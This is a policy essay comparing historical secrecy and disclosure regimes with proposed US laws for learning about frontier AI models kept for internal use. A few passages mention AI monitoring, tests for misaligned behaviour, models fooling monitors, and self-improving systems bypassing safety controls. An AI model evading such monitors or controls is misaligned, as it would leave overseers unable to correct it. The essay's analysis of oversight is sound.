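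*Cracking open the Soviet biological weapons system, 1990* (Hoffman, 2010) publishes, in English, internal Soviet papers in which officials who knew about the programme argue over what to disclose. On 5 January 1990 the Foreign Ministry sent 15 people a draft proposing to exchange some information with the Americans. The defence minister objected because this would contradict years of denials, and the deputy foreign minister, Viktor Karpov, withdrew the wording the next day. Two Communist Party staff members still complained that he had "no right to disclose" such matters, even in an internal draft.

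In May 1990 the British and American ambassadors confronted Moscow with what they had learned about its biological weapons programme. A day later, the Politburo member responsible for military industry sent President Mikhail Gorbachev a very selective account of it. Hoffman concludes that Soviet officials lied to one another and to their president. It is uncertain how much Gorbachev was deceived. The Politburo had apparently discussed destroying the stockpiles by late 1986, so he probably knew that the programme existed but not everything it was doing. His foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, took part in the concealment and in August 1990 told his American counterpart that the country had no biological weapons.

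Boris Yeltsin, Russia's first president, admitted the programme in 1992 and ordered it to stop, then complained that his subordinates were stonewalling him. He had no independent legislature or inspectorate with experience of the programme to send in, which makes the Soviet case extreme. But negotiators of any future AI agreement would face the same difficulty, because a diplomat can sincerely deny that a programme exists if nobody has told him about it.

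### Whom the law says officials must tell

After the war, Congress tried to make sure it would not be left out again. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 created the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, with nine members from each chamber, and required the new Atomic Energy Commission to keep the committee "fully and currently informed". Congress passed the act without knowing that Roosevelt had promised Winston Churchill in 1943 not to use the bomb against anyone without British consent. The committee learned of the promise in May 1947, and some members were appalled.

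The committee was probably the best-informed group that Congress has ever had on a secret technology. It had expert staff and could write the laws it wanted. But for its first few years, its members preferred not to be told how many bombs the country had. Full information later made them experts, but they also came to support nuclear power and weapons so strongly that critics doubted the committee could regulate either. Congress abolished it in 1977.

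In 1987, after a decade of rapid growth in secret military spending, Congress passed a law requiring the Pentagon to report each year on its special access programmes to the four committees that authorise and fund defence. The Pentagon must also notify the committees 30 days before starting a new programme. The Secretary of Defense can withhold details from the reports if including them would harm national security, but must then give them to the chair and the senior opposition member of each committee. The Pentagon calls programmes reported this way "waived".

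Covert action, in which the government tries to influence events abroad without admitting its role, has separate rules. The president must inform the two intelligence committees before an operation starts. In extraordinary circumstances, the president may limit this notice to eight members of Congress: the party leaders in each chamber and the most senior member from each party on each committee.

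| Programme | Who in Congress must be told | When |
|---|---|---|
| Atomic energy, 1946–1977 | a joint committee of 18 | continuously |
| Special access programme | the four defence committees | yearly, and 30 days before a new programme starts |
| Waived special access programme | up to eight members of those committees | on the same schedule, with the reason for the waiver |
| Covert action | both intelligence committees | before it starts |
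| Covert action with limited notice | eight leaders | before it starts, or "in a timely fashion" afterwards |

The A-12 is a fair test of the 1987 law, which was already in force when the aircraft got into trouble. Congress knew that the A-12 existed and roughly how much it would cost, but not that the figures were out of date. If the Pentagon's own leaders did not know either, the law gave Congress no way to find out. A legislature that relies on the executive's account of a secret programme also relies on how well the executive oversees that programme.

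The rule on covert action had failed more plainly a few years earlier. In January 1986 President Reagan approved secret arms sales to Iran and told the CIA not to inform Congress. The law at the time required the president to notify Congress "in a timely fashion". Congress found out in November, after a Lebanese magazine published the story. In 1991 Congress required the president to approve each covert operation in writing, but it still did not define "timely".

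Briefing only a few legislators can also leave them unable to evaluate what they are told. After the attacks of September 2001, the NSA began collecting Americans' communications without the usual court warrants, and the White House briefed only a handful of congressional leaders. In July 2003 one of them, Senator Jay Rockefeller, wrote to the vice-president by hand because he could not let a typist see the letter. He said he was neither a technician nor a lawyer, and could not evaluate the programme without staff to consult. He kept a sealed copy of the letter. The programme continued, and most of Congress learned of it from The New York Times in December 2005.

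Rockefeller had been informed on time and by the right people, but he lacked the means to understand the programme and had little power to stop it. A senator who gets a 20-minute briefing on a dangerous AI model, with no engineer to advise her, would be in much the same position.

Inspectors general, the internal watchdogs of federal agencies, can do some of what Rockefeller could not, because they have cleared staff and can read the files. An inspector general gave the clearest account of the A-12's failure, after a congressman asked for it. But they can do this work only as long as the president tolerates them. In January 2025 President Trump dismissed about 17 of them, including the Pentagon's.

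### Secret government work on AI

The US government keeps other AI work from the public besides the classified benchmark and the unpublished review framework. On 5 June 2026 Trump signed National Security Presidential Memorandum 11, on the use of AI by military and intelligence agencies. It directs the agencies to work with companies to make the most advanced models "broadly available" to national security staff, according to the Congressional Research Service. The agencies must also help companies protect their data centres, which can involve joint testing and research.

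These agencies may therefore use a model for classified work long before most legislators know it exists. The memorandum requires the systems they adopt to be reliable, controllable and lawful, but the agencies will be the first to judge whether they are. The Congressional Research Service notes that Congress may oversee these activities. That does not by itself require the agencies to report them.

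The executive order on frontier models also relies on money that Congress has already approved. The Congressional Research Service notes that the Treasury had made no specific 2027 funding request for the order's clearinghouse for AI security flaws, and that it is unclear what resources the benchmark needs or which agencies should do the work. Relying on existing money avoids a budget request, which is one of the few occasions when an agency has to explain itself to legislators. This is not evidence of concealment, because executive orders often rely on existing budgets.

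None of the three reporting duties fits this work well. The law on special access programmes would apply only if the Pentagon had given the benchmark that status, and nothing public suggests it has. Testing an American company's model is not covert action. The NSA must keep the intelligence committees informed of its "intelligence activities", but lawyers could disagree about whether a product test counts as one. The committees could still ask for a closed briefing, and they influence the agency's budget. Nobody appears to have said publicly which members, if any, have seen the threshold that makes a model "covered".

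The committees most likely to write a law on AI may have the weakest claim to information about secret programmes. The Commerce Department, which houses CAISI, answers mainly to the commerce and science committees, whose members don't routinely see the NSA's secrets.

Under the US executive order that has governed classification since 2009, the government can classify only information that it owns or controls, or that was produced by or for it. This covers the government's results from testing a company's model, and might cover a version built under a defence contract, but a company's model doesn't qualify merely because it is dangerous. Nuclear weapons are an exception, because American law treats much information about their design as secret from the moment anyone produces it. If a chatbot worked out a new weapon design, the output could therefore be secret information that the chatbot's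 developer wasn't cleared to read.

### Why keep it secret?

The best argument for classifying the benchmark is that publishing it would help people beat it. A developer that knew the threshold could adjust a model to score just below it, and the test tasks might give attackers useful ideas. With biological and nuclear weapons, even the questions an expert asks can reveal which steps matter.

The Soviet programme illustrates that danger. American scientists and the Pentagon had published a great deal about their research on germ weapons, including designs for small bombs to spread the germs. Soviet engineers apparently copied one of these designs almost directly.

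Briefing legislators adds some risk too. In January 1953 the physicist John Wheeler lost a document about the hydrogen bomb on an overnight train. It came from a history that the staff of Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy had written. The FBI searched the train and the track but never found the document.

The Congressional Research Service warns that collecting details of AI models in federal systems could attract attackers. A government that asks for more information to oversee a model therefore has to protect that information at least as well as the developer does.

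Representative Lori Trahan argues instead for civilian control. She co-sponsors the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill that would put a civilian-led federal body in charge of overseeing advanced AI. She said this work belongs in an agency "where it can be seen and questioned", Nolan reports. Security officials are also responsible for using AI against foreign adversaries, so they may be slow to restrict a model they want to use themselves. A civilian agency has less of that conflict of interest, though the Joint Committee's enthusiasm for nuclear power suggests that civilian overseers can develop one too.

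Openness also helps people prepare for attacks. If officials classify too much of what they learn about a model's abilities, the people who most need to prepare will not learn of the danger until the first attack. A hospital, for example, can't use a warning to fix its computers if its staff are not cleared to read it.

The two sides are mostly talking about different information, so they disagree less than it may seem. The risks of theft and of spreading weapons knowledge are good reasons to protect test questions, model weights and descriptions of particular flaws, but weak reasons to hide how many models the government has tested, which kinds of danger it looks for, or whether a developer has refused to take part. Officials have shown that they can separate these two kinds of information. In 2025 Anthropic and the National Nuclear Security Administration, which maintains the American nuclear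 arsenal, announced a filter for dangerous questions about nuclear weapons. The agency had supplied indicators of risk that the company could use without seeing the underlying secrets. They reported 96% accuracy in early tests, though that is their own figure.

### A government-run AI project

Some people want the state to build the most advanced AI itself, or to take control of the companies that do. In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like" programme to develop artificial general intelligence (AI that matches or exceeds people at most mental work). Earlier that year Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted in *Situational Awareness* that the government would start such a project by 2027 or 2028 and move the leading researchers to a secure site.

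The United States has so far taken a more modest step, the Genesis Mission, which Trump launched in November 2025. The Energy Department is to use its laboratories' data and computers to build an AI platform for scientific research. Trump's order compared the mission to the Manhattan Project in urgency and ambition, but unlike that project, it was public from the first day.

The main argument for a government project is security. A state can vet staff, guard buildings and defend networks against foreign spies better than a company can. A president would also no longer have to rely on a developer's goodwill to learn what the best model could do. Opponents doubt that a project this large would stay secret. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that China would notice it and might sabotage it. Forethought, a research organisation, concluded in *Should There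 Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) that merging the leading efforts would probably do more harm than good, mainly because it would concentrate too much power.

Developers would still know more than the state about a project the government ran. Private companies would probably still do much of the work, as they did on the A-12, and their managers would still have reasons to report good news. The officials running the project would also know more about it than the rest of government. Some laws that now apply to private developers might not apply to the project. The EU AI Act, for example, exempts AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes.

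A secret AI project could also be harder for legislators to notice than the atomic bomb project was. The Manhattan Project employed about 120,000 people when Patterson wrote his memorandum, and he complained that members of Congress were hearing rumours from their constituents about waste and expensive housing. The members wanted to know why they could find out nothing officially. An AI project might need only a few hundred researchers, working with data centres that are already publicly known. If AI systems did much of the research, it might need even fewer, leaving very few people who could alert legislators.

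## Which proposals would close the gap, and what would they cost?

Under most of the AI bills and proposals in Washington at the end of 2026, officials would not learn about a powerful model that its developer never released, because the requirements apply only when a company releases a model or something goes wrong. Under a few, officials would learn about such a model, and the least burdensome of these require little more than a regular report.

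The proposals can be tested on the example company used earlier to compare the laws, except that the company now plans to keep its new model for its own use. Its staff start using the model on 1 January 2027. The model is more capable than any on sale, and nothing goes wrong with it. If a proposal were already in force, would officials know that the model existed, what it could do and how staff were using it, and how soon would they know?

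### Rules that would reach an unreleased model

The America First Policy Institute offers three options. Each covers a model once it matches or beats the company's best existing model on the government's classified cyber benchmark, regardless of the company's release plans.

The mildest option keeps the voluntary framework under Executive Order 14409 but interprets it as giving officials access as soon as a model reaches that level, even during development. In the test case, officials could examine the model before 1 January if the company chose to take part.

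Under the strictest option, the president would require top companies to hand over such models to the NSA, the Treasury and other agencies. The requirement would also cover models that would probably qualify if tested, which is sensible because a company may not be able to run a classified test itself. But the institute does not name a statute that would give the president this power, and the doubts raised in Just Security about compulsory review without a statute would apply too.

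The remaining option is a regular report, perhaps monthly, which could be compulsory or voluntary. It would give benchmark scores, the computing power used for undisclosed models, and weaknesses in the models and the systems that run them. Officials would hear about the model by about the end of January, but would have to rely solely on the company's account of what it could do.

All three options focus narrowly on hacking, as the benchmark does, so a model that was much better than its predecessor at AI research but no better at hacking would trigger none of them. The institute wants similar benchmarks for other dangers, such as biological weapons, once models become capable enough. The three options would also reveal little about what staff do with a model.

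Charnock and colleagues drew up a list of questions that would fill in much of that.

| Subject | What the developer would report |
|---|---|
| Capabilities | how the internal model relates to released ones; scores on a few public tests of programming and AI research; its share of the computing power used to run models internally; any large lead over public models, for example in cyberattack |
| Use | which tasks it does; whether it works unsteered for seconds, hours or days; what share of changes to the training process a human expert reviews |
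| Safeguards | how the company monitors and limits the model; whether staff have tried to make it fool the monitors; results of tests for misaligned behaviour |
| Governance | which uses the company forbids; roughly how many staff have access, and how senior they are; how it would respond to worrying behaviour |

An internal model can do much more with more computing power, so asking what share of the company's computing it uses may tell officials more about its abilities than asking how large its training run was. If they learn that the model is a variant of a released one, they can also guess what safety training it has had.

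Developers could already use the list, which is not a bill, for the summaries they must send to California and, from January, to New York. In the test case, officials would get new scores within 90 days. Nobody would check the developers' answers, and Charnock and colleagues admit that the best models may soon reach the maximum score on the tests they recommend.

Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) would add that check. Its *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026), published in August, proposes a federal law for companies that have trained, or begun to train, a model using at least 10^26 operations and have spent at least $100 million on training in the past year. The proposed law explicitly covers internal use. In *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI*, DiMolfetta (2026) reported in October on an ARI framework with much the same purpose.

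ARI models its reporting system on the rules for publicly traded American companies, which file results every quarter and report major events within days. An AI developer would report every quarter on how far AI had taken over its research, including the share of computing power devoted to work that AI does on its own and the share of that work that a person checks. It would also have to report any material change within four business days of discovering it.

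If managers in the test case realised on Monday 4 January that the new model could take over a large part of their research, the notice would be due that Friday. If the change was too gradual for them to notice, officials might have to wait for the quarterly report. A model that was excellent at hacking but ordinary at research might not trigger this notice. ARI partly covers that case by requiring each company's safety framework to state when it will notify federal authorities about other dangers. Government staff would also test models and permanently supervise each developer, much as the Federal Reserve supervises the largest banks, so they would have a good chance of noticing a model that had not appeared in a report.

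### Amodei's waiting period

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), an essay published on 30 November, proposed five principles for legislation: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and a rule tying progress in capabilities to progress in safety. According to Infocom, the risk assessments would cover internal training and use, and government agencies or licensed outsiders would carry out the tests. Officials would therefore probably learn about the model in the test case before staff began to use it. But Amodei called the proposal an "early outline", and a bill would have to specify who receives the assessments and when.

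The most unusual part is the speed limit, which would bar a new model that advanced the frontier from helping to improve future models for 60 to 90 days. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports that a qualified agency could extend the wait. In the test case, the model could not begin such research until some time between 2 March and 1 April. Gupta's *Anthropic CEO calls for AI ‘speed limits’, delays next frontier model* quotes Amodei comparing the wait to a "control rod", the part of a nuclear reactor that keeps the chain reaction in check.

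Suppose a company takes six months to build a model, and each model halves the time needed to build the next one. Five generations would take 6 + 3 + 1.5 + 0.75 + 0.375 months, or about 11.6 months, and even a hundred generations would take less than a year. A two-month wait after each of the first four would add eight months, for a total of 19.6, and every later generation could add another two. The real delay would be shorter, because older models could keep working on the successor during the wait. The halving is an assumption, and Amodei himself thinks today's AI cannot yet build a successor without people.

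A waiting period would also help with a problem throughout the existing laws, which is that internal use has no clear beginning. A company would have to record when each model finished training and when that model began doing research, and officials could ask to see those dates. But a company that constantly retrains its models could dispute which version counts as new.

Anthropic is trying a 14-day wait of its own, with an exemption for safety work. It has also delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks. Both steps make the proposal more credible, but the 14-day wait is much shorter than the one Amodei wants the law to require.

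### Rules that begin at release, or after harm

The American AI Security Act would grant the strongest powers of any bill here, but it might not cover a secret model at all. Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced it on 10 November. According to MeriTalk, developers would have to give the NSA access to a powerful model before first releasing it or before deploying a substantially changed version. The NSA would have 30 days to examine the model and could take another 30. The company would generally have to follow the agency's recommendations, but could go ahead if the government missed its deadline.

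A model that never leaves the company has no initial release, so the NSA would see it only if the Commerce Department, which would write the detailed rules, counted internal use as deployment. For undisclosed models, that definition would probably matter more than the length of the review.

It is unclear whether the FRONTIER Act would close the gap. Representative Jay Obernolte introduced it on 23 July with five co-sponsors. *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) reports that it came out of a broader bill, the Great American AI Act. According to *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (Ripon Advance, 2026), the FRONTIER Act would require model cards (short public descriptions of models), risk-management frameworks, independent audits and incident reports, with heavier duties for larger developers. An auditor might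 find the model in the test case, but perhaps not for months.

Germer (2026), in *The accounting lesson Congress still hasn't applied to AI*, objects that oversight under this bill would begin too late without records made at the time and truly independent checks. An auditor who arrived in July would struggle to reconstruct what staff knew in January if nobody had written it down. Lau and colleagues relay a report that Representative Lori Trahan, a co-sponsor, is reworking the bill to require disclosure and audits when AI systems help build new models with little human involvement. That version would suit the test case much better, but Obernolte has not agreed to the changes.

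Anthropic gave members of Congress its own draft bill before Amodei's essay. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) explains that outside evaluators registered with the Commerce Department would regularly review each large developer and its models. They would have to report certain kinds of imminent risk to the department within 72 hours. An evaluator might therefore know all about the model in the test case but, having found no imminent danger, have no urgent reason to tell the government. The essay's proposal goes further than the draft bill because it would let the authorities hold back a model whenever safety had not kept up with its abilities. The draft bill would let a court stop a model only if it posed a near-term risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing over $1 billion in damage.

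The Senate proposals are less developed. In September, *Senators move to force AI companies to disclose more* (Gold, 2026) reported on a measure that the Federal Trade Commission, the consumer-protection agency, would enforce. Senator Maria Cantwell's framework, described in Crowell & Moring's *Proposed AI Governance Framework* (2026), would require an independent audit to confirm that a covered model meets federal standards before a company can release it. The framework also calls for closer oversight of systems that can improve themselves in ways that might bypass safety controls, and Congress could write that provision to cover internal models.

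Other senators want to make developers legally responsible for taking reasonable care. The AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, would let people sue over harm from badly designed AI products. A lawsuit can force a company to hand over revealing documents, but only after someone has been harmed. ExecutiveGov's *House Republicans Introduce Bills to Address AI Cyberthreats* describes the ROOT CAUSE Act, which has a similar limit. It would create a board to investigate major cyber incidents, including attacks that involve AI, but the board would have no regulatory power.

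Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders would go much further and ban AI too powerful for people to control. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* reports that Casar considers Amodei's plan insufficient. A ban would make some hidden models illegal, so employees would have a violation to report. But officials would still have to find the models, and a company that broke the ban would have a strong reason to say nothing about them.

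| Proposal | Status in early December 2026 | Would officials know that the model exists? | Would they know what it can do? | Would they know how staff use it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| America First Policy Institute, access to models | think-tank proposal | at once, if compulsory or if the company volunteers | yes, for cyberattack | mostly no |
| America First Policy Institute, reports | think-tank proposal | within about a month | from the company's own scores | only how much computing power it gets |
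| Charnock and colleagues' list | research proposal that companies could adopt now | within 90 days | from the company's own scores | yes, in the company's words |
| ARI's blueprint | advocacy proposal | within days if it changes AI research, otherwise probably within months | yes, from government tests | yes, for AI research |
| Amodei's five principles | outline | probably before use begins | yes, from required tests | probably, through evaluators |
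| American AI Security Act | in House committees | only if "deployment" includes internal use | the same | partly |
| FRONTIER Act, as introduced | in the House, under revision | perhaps, through an audit | perhaps | perhaps |
| Anthropic's draft bill | private draft | perhaps only if an evaluator finds an imminent risk | the same | the same |
| Cantwell's framework | outline | probably not, unless it covers internal systems that improve themselves | the same | the same |

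### What could happen in 2027

Every bill still pending in the current Congress will lapse on 3 January 2027, two days after the model in the test case goes into use. Democrats will control the next Congress, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. Most bills need 60 votes to pass the Senate, so 56 Democrats would need at least four Republicans to join them. Overriding a veto by President Trump would take 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate, 31 and 11 more than the Democrats are known to have.

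Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) finds bipartisan support for mandatory rules on frontier models but considers the scope and timing of any law uncertain. *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) adds that the White House may be unreceptive. The most likely federal law may be a narrow one that gives officials more information but little power to stop anything.

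Trump gave the Super Intelligence Force 120 days to report on the risks and opportunities of AI when he announced it on 4 October, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026). The report is therefore due around 1 February 2027. The Force, which Jay Clayton leads, is supposed to consult AI companies, operators of critical infrastructure, consumers and religious groups.

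The Force's best-known contribution to oversight so far is its October statement that companies must notify the government of incidents, but the test case involves no incident. The February report could include a request that companies also disclose their internal models, and many would probably comply with a request from the president's own office. But a later president could drop the policy in a day, as Trump did with Biden's reporting rule.

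California could act without waiting for the federal government. A short amendment to SB 53 could require each quarterly summary to list the models in internal use, with their training compute and main test results. This would do more than updating the law's definitions of the models and developers it covers, which are not the main weakness because the model in the test case is well within them. SB 53 already requires a state department to recommend whether to update those definitions, by the start of 2027 and every year after. The amendment would also do more than the Carnegie Endowment's call for better information about incidents, which would not help in this case.

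### Secrets that leave the company

Companies have good reason to worry about disclosing what they know. A frontier developer's most valuable knowledge is often which methods work, and the developer cannot patent most of that knowledge or get it back once a rival has it. A competitor could save months just by learning that an approach had succeeded. Developers who expect to lose that advantage may also invest less in finding new methods.

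Government agencies sometimes lose secrets to hackers. In 2016 hackers broke into the Securities and Exchange Commission's filing system, which receives the kind of company report that ARI takes as its model, and stole results that companies had not yet published. Traders used those results to make more than $4 million. An intelligence service would be harder to keep out than these hackers. In 2015 the US government disclosed that hackers, widely believed to be working for China, had stolen background-check records on about 21.5 million people.

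ARI's proposal would keep reports confidential, exempt trade secrets from freedom-of-information requests, and publish only a summary of the least sensitive part. Federal employees who leak trade secrets can already go to prison. Any public version could be rough or delayed, as Charnock and colleagues suggest. None of this would stop a capable spy, so what the reports contain matters more. A rival would benefit from knowing that a model exists, how much compute was used to train it and how it scored on a few tests, but nobody could rebuild the model from that information.

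The report that the America First Policy Institute proposes would be a far better target for spies, because it would also list weaknesses in the companies' models and infrastructure. A thief who stole that one government file would learn how to break into every leading developer. Officials could instead inspect the information at each company's offices without taking a copy.

Charnock and colleagues concede that confidentiality protects a company from its competitors and the press, but not from a regulator that dislikes what it reads. ARI tries to reduce this risk by promising that no company will face a penalty for a truthful disclosure alone. This matters because a company that expects to suffer for its honesty will write the vaguest report it can. But officials could still restrict a dangerous model after reading about it, and a law that stopped them from doing so would defeat its own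 purpose.

### Would disclosure make companies race?

If a company announced that it had moved much of its computing power to internal research, its rivals might feel they had to do the same. Because of this risk, Charnock and colleagues recommend that companies give such figures only to regulators or outsiders bound by confidentiality agreements.

A confidential report would probably add little to the existing pressure, even if it leaked, because competitors can already see that Google is moving fast. Freedom Bunker quotes Google's Logan Kilpatrick as saying in September that the company was seeing "early signs of recursive self-improvement", and Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November.

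The harder problem is a race between countries. If American officials learned that a company was close to automating its research, some might want to speed up that work to stay ahead of China. But secrecy would not reliably prevent that, because executives could still tell the officials most likely to help them.

### Time and money

A notice takes very little time to prepare. The test results on Charnock and colleagues' list are harder to produce, because the tests need a lot of computing power and careful preparation. But developers already run most of these tests before releasing a model, so most of the extra work would be testing models they keep to themselves.

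A compulsory wait would be a much greater burden on developers. Freedom Bunker reports that Amodei called his company's own six-week delay "very substantial", because leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. A wait of 60 to 90 days would be even longer. If it applied to every American developer, none would fall behind the others, but Chinese companies would keep going.

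Amodei puts the American lead over China at no more than 6 to 12 months in most cases. If each wait delayed American developers by a full two months and China never paused, the waits for three generations of models would use up a six-month lead. That is the worst case, since American staff could keep working with older models during each wait. Amodei proposes protecting the lead by blocking sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China and cutting off its remote access to data centres. If those controls failed, that would considerably weaken the case for a long wait but would not affect the case for a simple notice.

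The government would have to spend more too. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, recommends giving CAISI at least $84 million a year and having it advise senior officials directly. The sum is more than eight times CAISI's present budget, but less than a tenth of AI Frontiers' estimate of the cost of training one frontier model. Without money on this scale, too few people in government would have time to read the reports that most of the proposals would produce.

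### Do the rules favour large firms?

Large companies can pay for lawyers and compliance staff more easily than small ones, and they often help write the rules. Freedom Bunker quotes Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, as saying that rules like Amodei's would let the leading developers "close the club behind them".

Nearly all of the proposals exempt smaller companies, but such an exemption can also cover a secret programme. According to Baker Botts, Anthropic's framework applies to developers of very large models if their yearly AI revenue exceeds $500 million or their yearly AI research budget exceeds $1 billion. Safe Superintelligence has no product, so it could train a very powerful model and remain exempt as long as it spent less than $1 billion a year on AI research. ARI's threshold of $100 million in training costs would be more likely to include it. For undisclosed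 models, spending is a better test than revenue, because a company can build a dangerous model without selling anything.

The present voluntary system may favour large firms even more than a law would, because a published law would at least let small developers read the rules they had to follow. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, points out that only large companies have read the White House framework, and that officials largely left out open-source developers. Gold (2026), in *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework*, reported that more than two dozen organisations from both sides of politics had asked the White House to publish the framework.

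### Who should be told?

If only the president's staff know about a powerful model, they could use that knowledge to reward friendly companies, punish critical ones or get the model for themselves. Le Pogam mainly objects that Amodei's plan discusses controlling AI at length but never addresses controlling the officials who could stop it. Because of this risk, the Institute for Progress' *Preparing for Automated AI R&D* recommends avoiding any regulatory system that officials are likely to misuse.

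It is better to limit what any one official can do with the information than to keep the government uninformed, because a company's executives could also misuse a secret model. Under ARI's plan, only named senior officials could order a company to stop developing or using a model in an emergency. The order would lapse after 72 hours unless they asked a court to extend it, and the court would need substantial evidence of severe harm that was happening or imminent. Anthropic's draft would give officials less power, since the Commerce Department could act only by persuading a federal judge in Washington.

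Courts can stop officials from misusing a power, but they can do little about officials quietly passing information to an ally. Limiting that requires someone outside the executive to have the information too. ARI proposes publishing a yearly overview, while the America First Policy Institute's options mention only executive agencies. Requiring the same report to go to a few committees of Congress, with technical staff to interpret it, would make it harder for a president to be the only politician who knew.

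The proposals also differ on whether an intelligence agency or a civilian one should be in charge. Gottheimer would give the reviews to the NSA, and argues that outside testing groups lack the capacity and security clearances to replace the government. Cantwell would have NIST write the standards, Anthropic would give only Commerce the power to seek a halt, and Trahan wants a civilian body. The NSA is clearly better placed to judge whether a model could break into a military network, but it is less obviously suited to judging whether a company still understands the research its AI is doing. A civilian agency would also find it easier to explain its decisions in public.

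The work can be divided between a civilian agency, which would receive the reports and decide what to do about them, and the NSA, which would test particular abilities at the agency's request. Both would need the same up-to-date information. When two FAA groups were looking at the 737 MAX, only one of them knew how its software had changed.

### Can the government make a company speak?

A developer could challenge a disclosure law under the First Amendment to the US Constitution, which limits the government's power to force people and companies to say things. In August 2024 a federal appeals court kept part of a California law on hold because it probably violated the First Amendment. The law required online businesses to write reports on how their services might expose children to harmful material. California argued that the reports would stay confidential, but the judges replied that the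 First Amendment can apply even when only the government reads what a company has to write.

That ruling makes it harder to defend laws that require a developer to say how dangerous it thinks its model is. But governments have long required companies to report facts, such as side effects of medicines and financial results, and the California ruling was based largely on the fact that businesses had to give opinions about controversial content. A biological weapon is also much easier to define than content that is bad for children. A law would be legally safest if it required developers to report when staff began using a model, its training compute, its test results and the tasks it does. Those facts would also be enough to inform officials about the model in the test case.
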